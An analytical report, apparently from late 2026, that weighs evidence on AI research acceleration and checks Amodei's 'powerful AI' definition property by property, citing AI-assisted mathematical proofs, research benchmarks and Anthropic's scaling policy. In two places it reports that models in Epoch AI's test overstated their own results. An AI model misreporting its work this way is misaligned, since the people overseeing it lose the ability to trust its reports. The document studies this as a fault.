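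Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt, its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the lab credited an unusually good result from one new model to more computing power and investment. AI was already writing most of Google's production code, so a company can automate most of its coding without its models improving noticeably faster. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The speed-up may have been too recent or too small to show in the index.

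These findings can all be correct, since they cover different companies and use different measures. OpenAI's loss data show the largest change but provide the least evidence of its cause. METR had the best access and the most relevant evidence, and its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Progress at the leading companies has probably sped up by 1.4 to 2 times in the past year, and AI is responsible for an uncertain share of that.

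People draw very different conclusions from a speed-up of this size. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. After METR's report, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

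The disagreement is partly about how much progress remains. If powerful AI was two years away in December 2026 at the old pace, doubling the pace would bring it by the end of 2027. If it was four years away, doubling the pace would bring it by the end of 2028, and reaching it by the end of 2027 would take an average pace of nearly four times the old one. AI progress could reach that pace if each generation speeds up work on the next by more than the last one did, but a one-time increase of the kind nostalgebraist describes would bring powerful AI about a year late.

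## What AI can do in late 2026, set against the definition of powerful AI

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that powerful AI did not exist yet. AI has since helped to prove the most famous open problem in mathematics, so his answer is rechecked below against each property listed in *Machines of Loving Grace*. That list is stricter than the version Anthropic sent to the White House.

### Mathematics

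Amodei's first example of what powerful AI could do was proving unsolved theorems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero that matter for counting prime numbers lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes below x never differs from the estimate given by a standard formula by much more than the square root of x. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the formula gives about 78,628. The difference is about 130, which is less than the square root of one million, 1,000.

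Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, so Claude had not proved something subtly easier. Several independent programs then checked every step, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

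*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. The check also covered a more general theorem that applies to narrower groups of primes, such as those that end in 7. All 175,187 files passed.

Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. The length of the compact version shows that at least 98 percent of the original was unnecessary. Mathematicians are also still far from understanding the argument. Rubinstein's guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long in its second draft and still relies on thirteen statements that he has not proved there.

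Alpöge says he had worked with Claude for months. He saw how to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified version of the problem, then steered Claude to a setting where the same combination might work for the full problem. Claude then did most of the technical work, much of it in areas where Alpöge says he is not an expert, and proposed at least one step that astonished him.

In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had made a serious attempt on the hypothesis and failed. It did prove that at least 67.2 percent of the relevant points lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6 percent. Nobody has determined how much of the progress between August and November came from Alpöge's guidance and how much from better models.

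Other results needed less help from people. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Quanta Magazine compared Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, counts 706 significant results in that release, presumably by different rules. On either count, an AI system had solved hundreds of research problems within a short time, mostly without a mathematician's guidance.

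On November 24 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing that accounts for most of the arithmetic in AI. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps, and researchers had spent decades lowering the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. According to Maier (2026), *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI claims that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. With that exponent, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 for very large grids, compared with 8 for the school method. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it independently.

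The November paper adds a proof that no method can do better. This is probably the more impressive half, because the proof has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2, so the AI did more than fill in the details of what people already believed.

These results came at the end of a run that began in the spring. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 in July to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one can run a set of polynomial equations backwards. Another mathematician had suggested the problem to him. In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, have a fatal flaw, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl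 of controversy*. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof. Rumors circulated about where OpenAI's proof came from, and the company denied all the allegations.

In October an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and keeps the important points away from one edge of the region where they could lie. Human experts have worked through the proof, which they had not done with other recent AI proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

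Few people expected this. Williams notes that superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by the end of the year. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

AI meets Amodei's standard in its ability to prove theorems. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but no living mathematician has a single-year record comparable to AI's. People chose many of the problems, but this contributed less than it might seem to because the biggest ones were already famous. It is much less clear whether AI can also pose the questions that open up a new field, since a proof checker can't judge that.

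### Biology, programming, engineering and writing

Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, has to beat a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and he named five as examples. Williams sets out two ways to read the Riemann proof. The first is as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, called the hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary" for such AI, and one that people had named in advance. The second is that the intelligence needed to prove it may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. Williams suggests we might live in a strange world where AI solves the hardest math problems but struggles to plan a wedding.

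The evidence in programming is nearly as good as in mathematics. Claude's C compiler is a fair example of the difficult codebases Amodei had in mind, though agents wrote low-quality code on such large projects. A top engineer would also decide what is worth building, and people still make most of those decisions.

Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is much better at this than any person, but it does little else. Powerful AI would also have to choose the problem, design the system and work out what to do with the predictions, all of which people did for AlphaFold.

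Biology also has no equivalent of Lean. A computer can check a proof in hours, while a proposed drug has to be tested in cells, animals and patients. If a model proposed a cancer treatment in the summer of 2026, nobody could know by December whether it worked. AI may therefore be better at biology than its confirmed results suggest, but untested ideas can't show that AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner.

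Engineering is too broad for any one test to settle, and writing has no agreed test at all.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, covers AI that could automate research in energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now the company evaluates only the automation of AI research, partly because that subject "likely plays to AI systems' current strengths" and partly because it is easier to assess. If AI falls short in AI research, its best-documented research field outside mathematics, it is unlikely to be ahead of the top people in most other fields.

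AI meets the standard in one of Amodei's five fields and comes close in a second. That falls short of the "most fields" his definition requires, although the case against AI in the other three rests mainly on a lack of evidence.

### Inventing and judging AI research

Published tests show much weaker results for AI in AI research than in mathematics, even though AI research consists largely of mathematics, programming and experiments that run on computers.

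Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the human method. After running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results when they wrote them up, which would be a serious fault in a researcher working alone.

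Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method. Because of that knowledge, their scores can't show whether they could have invented the method themselves. The scores do suggest that knowing about the method was not enough for the models to make full use of it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on two research questions that human researchers had already studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to give a success rate, but the outcome fits Greenblatt's experience that poor judgment was a bigger obstacle for agents than lack of technical skill.

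*TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests judgment directly. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and must pick the one that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time over 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Wang repeated the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, scored below it.

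With 92 pairs, someone guessing at random would score between about 40 and 60 percent in 19 tries out of 20, so the best score from August is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the one below chance may reflect bad luck rather than worse judgment. The gap between models and people is more reliable, because someone whose true rate of agreement was 77 percent would rarely score under 68 on a test of this length. The experts can be wrong about which proposal is better, and a model could in principle disagree with them and be right, but a model with that kind of insight should also be able to predict which proposal experts would prefer.

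Claude Fable 5 helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July but then achieved 2 percent of the gain in Epoch AI's test. A single counterexample disproves a conjecture, and a computer can check a candidate almost instantly, so a model can try a huge number of ideas and keep what works. Training methods are harder to test because one that looks good in a small experiment may fail in a larger one, and each experiment costs money. The attempts also differed in effort. Alpöge spent months on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and the resources of a leading AI company, while the models in Epoch AI's test had a fixed task and a much smaller budget.

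Since Epoch AI ran its two clean tests, Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced the models tested with stronger ones, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2. The study by Kirgis and colleagues is even older. Only the November run of *TASTE* covers a model that was among the best available in December. None of the tests covers the systems companies keep for their own staff. Public tests probably understate what the leading companies have, since OpenAI used an internal model on the Navier-Stokes problem and Anthropic used an unreleased Claude for its August result.

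### Working alone for days or weeks

Powerful AI has to work without supervision on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. The best public example is a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, but nobody had completed a version that a computer could check until Anthropic published one in September 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days.

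A small team started the run in early August. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem in Lean and occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents, but they wrote none of the mathematics and no other Lean. The agents divided the argument into smaller statements, checked that those statements meant what they should, and proved them in parallel. These included some major theorems that the main proof depends on.

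Eleven days of nearly independent work clearly satisfies the definition for this kind of task, but the task is unusually favorable to AI agents. A proof already existed, and the agents could read it. Lean could check each step as an agent finished it, so an error in one place could not go unnoticed and ruin a week of work elsewhere. A project such as entering a new market or planning a clinical trial has no such check, and an agent could spend ten days building on a mistake it made on the first day.

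It is also a single success that the company chose to publish. An employer would want to know how often agents finish projects of this length, and no one can estimate that from one example. Claude's August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, also an ambitious project, failed at its main goal.

METR's time horizons provide a rate, but only for shorter tasks. Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours, or about two working days. Newer models very likely exceed this, so the lack of a higher figure is due more to the difficulty of building longer tests than to any limit of the models.

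The definition also requires AI to ask for clarification when it needs to. The Anthropic engineer's complaint about trivial requests that sound urgent suggests that agents are worse at this than a good employee, who knows which questions are worth interrupting someone for. Epoch AI also found that models overstated their own results, which suggests a similar weakness, because a manager who doesn't know a report is false won't know to ask about it.

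### Using computers and controlling equipment

By definition, a powerful AI has every interface that a remote worker has and uses them more skillfully than the most capable people in the world. The access is easier to achieve than the skill. In October 2024, Anthropic released the first version of Claude that could operate a mouse and keyboard, and agents now routinely search the web, run programs and work with files.

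The standard of skill is so high that one clear counterexample is enough to show AI doesn't meet it. *TASTE* provides one, because people are better than AI at reading two proposals and choosing between them, which is ordinary remote work. Another is picking clips from interviews, which Patel was still hiring people to do in early 2026.

For physical equipment, the definition requires only that the AI can control existing tools, robots or laboratory machines through a computer. An agent that can write and run code can send commands to any instrument that accepts them, so current models almost certainly meet the literal requirement in some laboratories. Nobody has established how well they do this across different kinds of equipment, or for how long without help, and Anthropic, which made the forecast, has decided not to evaluate robotics for now. Many laboratories also still depend on people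 to load samples, clean up spills and notice unusual smells, which limits what even a very capable AI can do there.

### Millions of copies at many times human speed

No AI company publishes how many copies of a model it can run, but Anthropic's revenue allows a rough estimate. Rijo reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If a copy writes 50 tokens a second continuously and customers pay $25 per million tokens, it would write about 400 million tokens in the quarter and cost customers about $9,900. Anthropic's revenue would then pay for about 1.7 million such copies.

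The real number of copies could be several times higher or lower. Agents usually read much more than they write, and customers pay for both. If reading accounts for three-quarters of the bill, the same revenue pays for only about 430,000 copies. If tokens cost less than $25 per million, it pays for more. The estimate covers only one company's paying customers, so it leaves out the chips the company uses for training and for its own staff. At least the largest companies could probably run Amodei's "millions" of copies, though most copies are doing routine work.

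The number of copies is likely to grow quickly. Rijo puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and related infrastructure. In the third quarter, the company spent $5 billion on short-term computing power at significantly higher prices than in its long-term contracts, so it is probably running as many copies as it can.

AI meets the speed requirement in Amodei's definition, which refers to how fast the AI takes in information and acts. In 2024, Amodei thought AI already worked at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes more than 2,000 words a minute, over 50 times as fast as a typical typist. The advantage on whole tasks is often smaller. Measured in working hours, Claude was about 8 to 12 times as fast as an engineer when it traced the fault that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs. An agent loses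 much of its advantage when it has to wait for a person or a long experiment, but the definition allows for waiting.

The copies can also work together, as dozens of agents did on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But a country would have far more agents, and a proof is easier to divide up than most projects because each part has an exact statement. Nobody has shown that a million copies could pursue a common goal without most of them duplicating or undoing one another's work. Amodei's list does not strictly require coordination on that scale, but the phrase "country of geniuses" implies it.

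### Anthropic's warning of dramatically accelerated progress

In the version of its prospectus filed on November 2, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo quotes the sentence from the risk factors, the part of a prospectus where a company warns investors what could go wrong. The sentence is easy to misread as an announcement that powerful AI is almost here.

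According to Europa Press, Anthropic based the statement on internal estimates and on expectations for future models, "not the current ones". In the company's view, no model that existed in November met the definition.

The July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives two ways to cross the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably results from automating research, and this is evidently what the prospectus refers to. It has two conditions:

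1. Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.
2. Automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

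Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, companies normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and improve their methods enough to get 3 times as much out of it, which together make training 9 times as effective. Doubled progress would therefore mean a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement in a year, not an 18-fold one.

Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to cross the threshold. Some readers thought an earlier version meant that it would, and Anthropic (2026) changed the wording in April to exclude that reading. The research staff's statement in March that they were producing 4 times as much therefore does not show that the company had crossed the threshold.

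In August Anthropic privately estimated a speed-up of about twofold, and METR later estimated about the same, which suggests that the company was close to the threshold by the autumn. But METR's range was wide, and its baseline differed from the policy's. In February Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an older threshold for automated research, but said that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

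The policy counts progress that Anthropic "expects", so the company could declare the threshold crossed based on a forecast, before anyone has seen a doubling. Europa Press reports that Anthropic's data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might also recognize a large acceleration only after it has happened. Companies have a legal reason to list risks that may never occur, so "may imminently" could mean a high probability or a fairly modest one.

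The threshold measures how fast AI is improving, while powerful AI is a level of ability. The pace of progress could double while AI still cannot write a good novel, run a laboratory or do an accountant's job. Even a model that replaced Anthropic's whole research staff would not need most of the properties on Amodei's list. But a powerful AI could almost certainly replace the research staff, since their work is mostly remote work of the kind the definition covers. The threshold should therefore come first. How soon powerful AI follows depends on what AI still cannot do by then and whether the acceleration continues.

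Anthropic also told investors that it doesn't expect to be able to safely use Claude to build successive generations of frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. It is considering changes to the policy to keep people in charge of the work. If it does keep them in charge, it may reach powerful AI later than its models' abilities would allow.

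### The definition, property by property

| Property | Status in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in mathematics | Met | Proofs of the Riemann hypothesis (with Alpöge's guidance) and the exponent of matrix multiplication |
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Partly met | Programming is close; biology, engineering and writing lack comparable evidence |
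| Every interface of a remote worker | Partly met | Agents use files, programs, mouse, keyboard and the internet; skill varies by task |
| More skilled than the most capable people at every remote task | Not met | Models judge research proposals worse than people do (*TASTE*) |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Partly met | 11 days on Fermat's Last Theorem; at least 16 hours at 50 percent success in METR's tests |
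| Controls tools, robots and laboratory equipment | Unmeasured | Possible wherever equipment accepts commands from a computer; no broad test of skill |
| Millions of copies | Unmeasured | Anthropic's revenue would pay for roughly 0.4 to 1.7 million, on assumed prices |
| 10 to 100 times human speed | Met | Over 50 times a typist's speed; about 10 times an engineer's on one difficult fault |
| Copies can work separately or together | Met | Dozens of agents shared the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |
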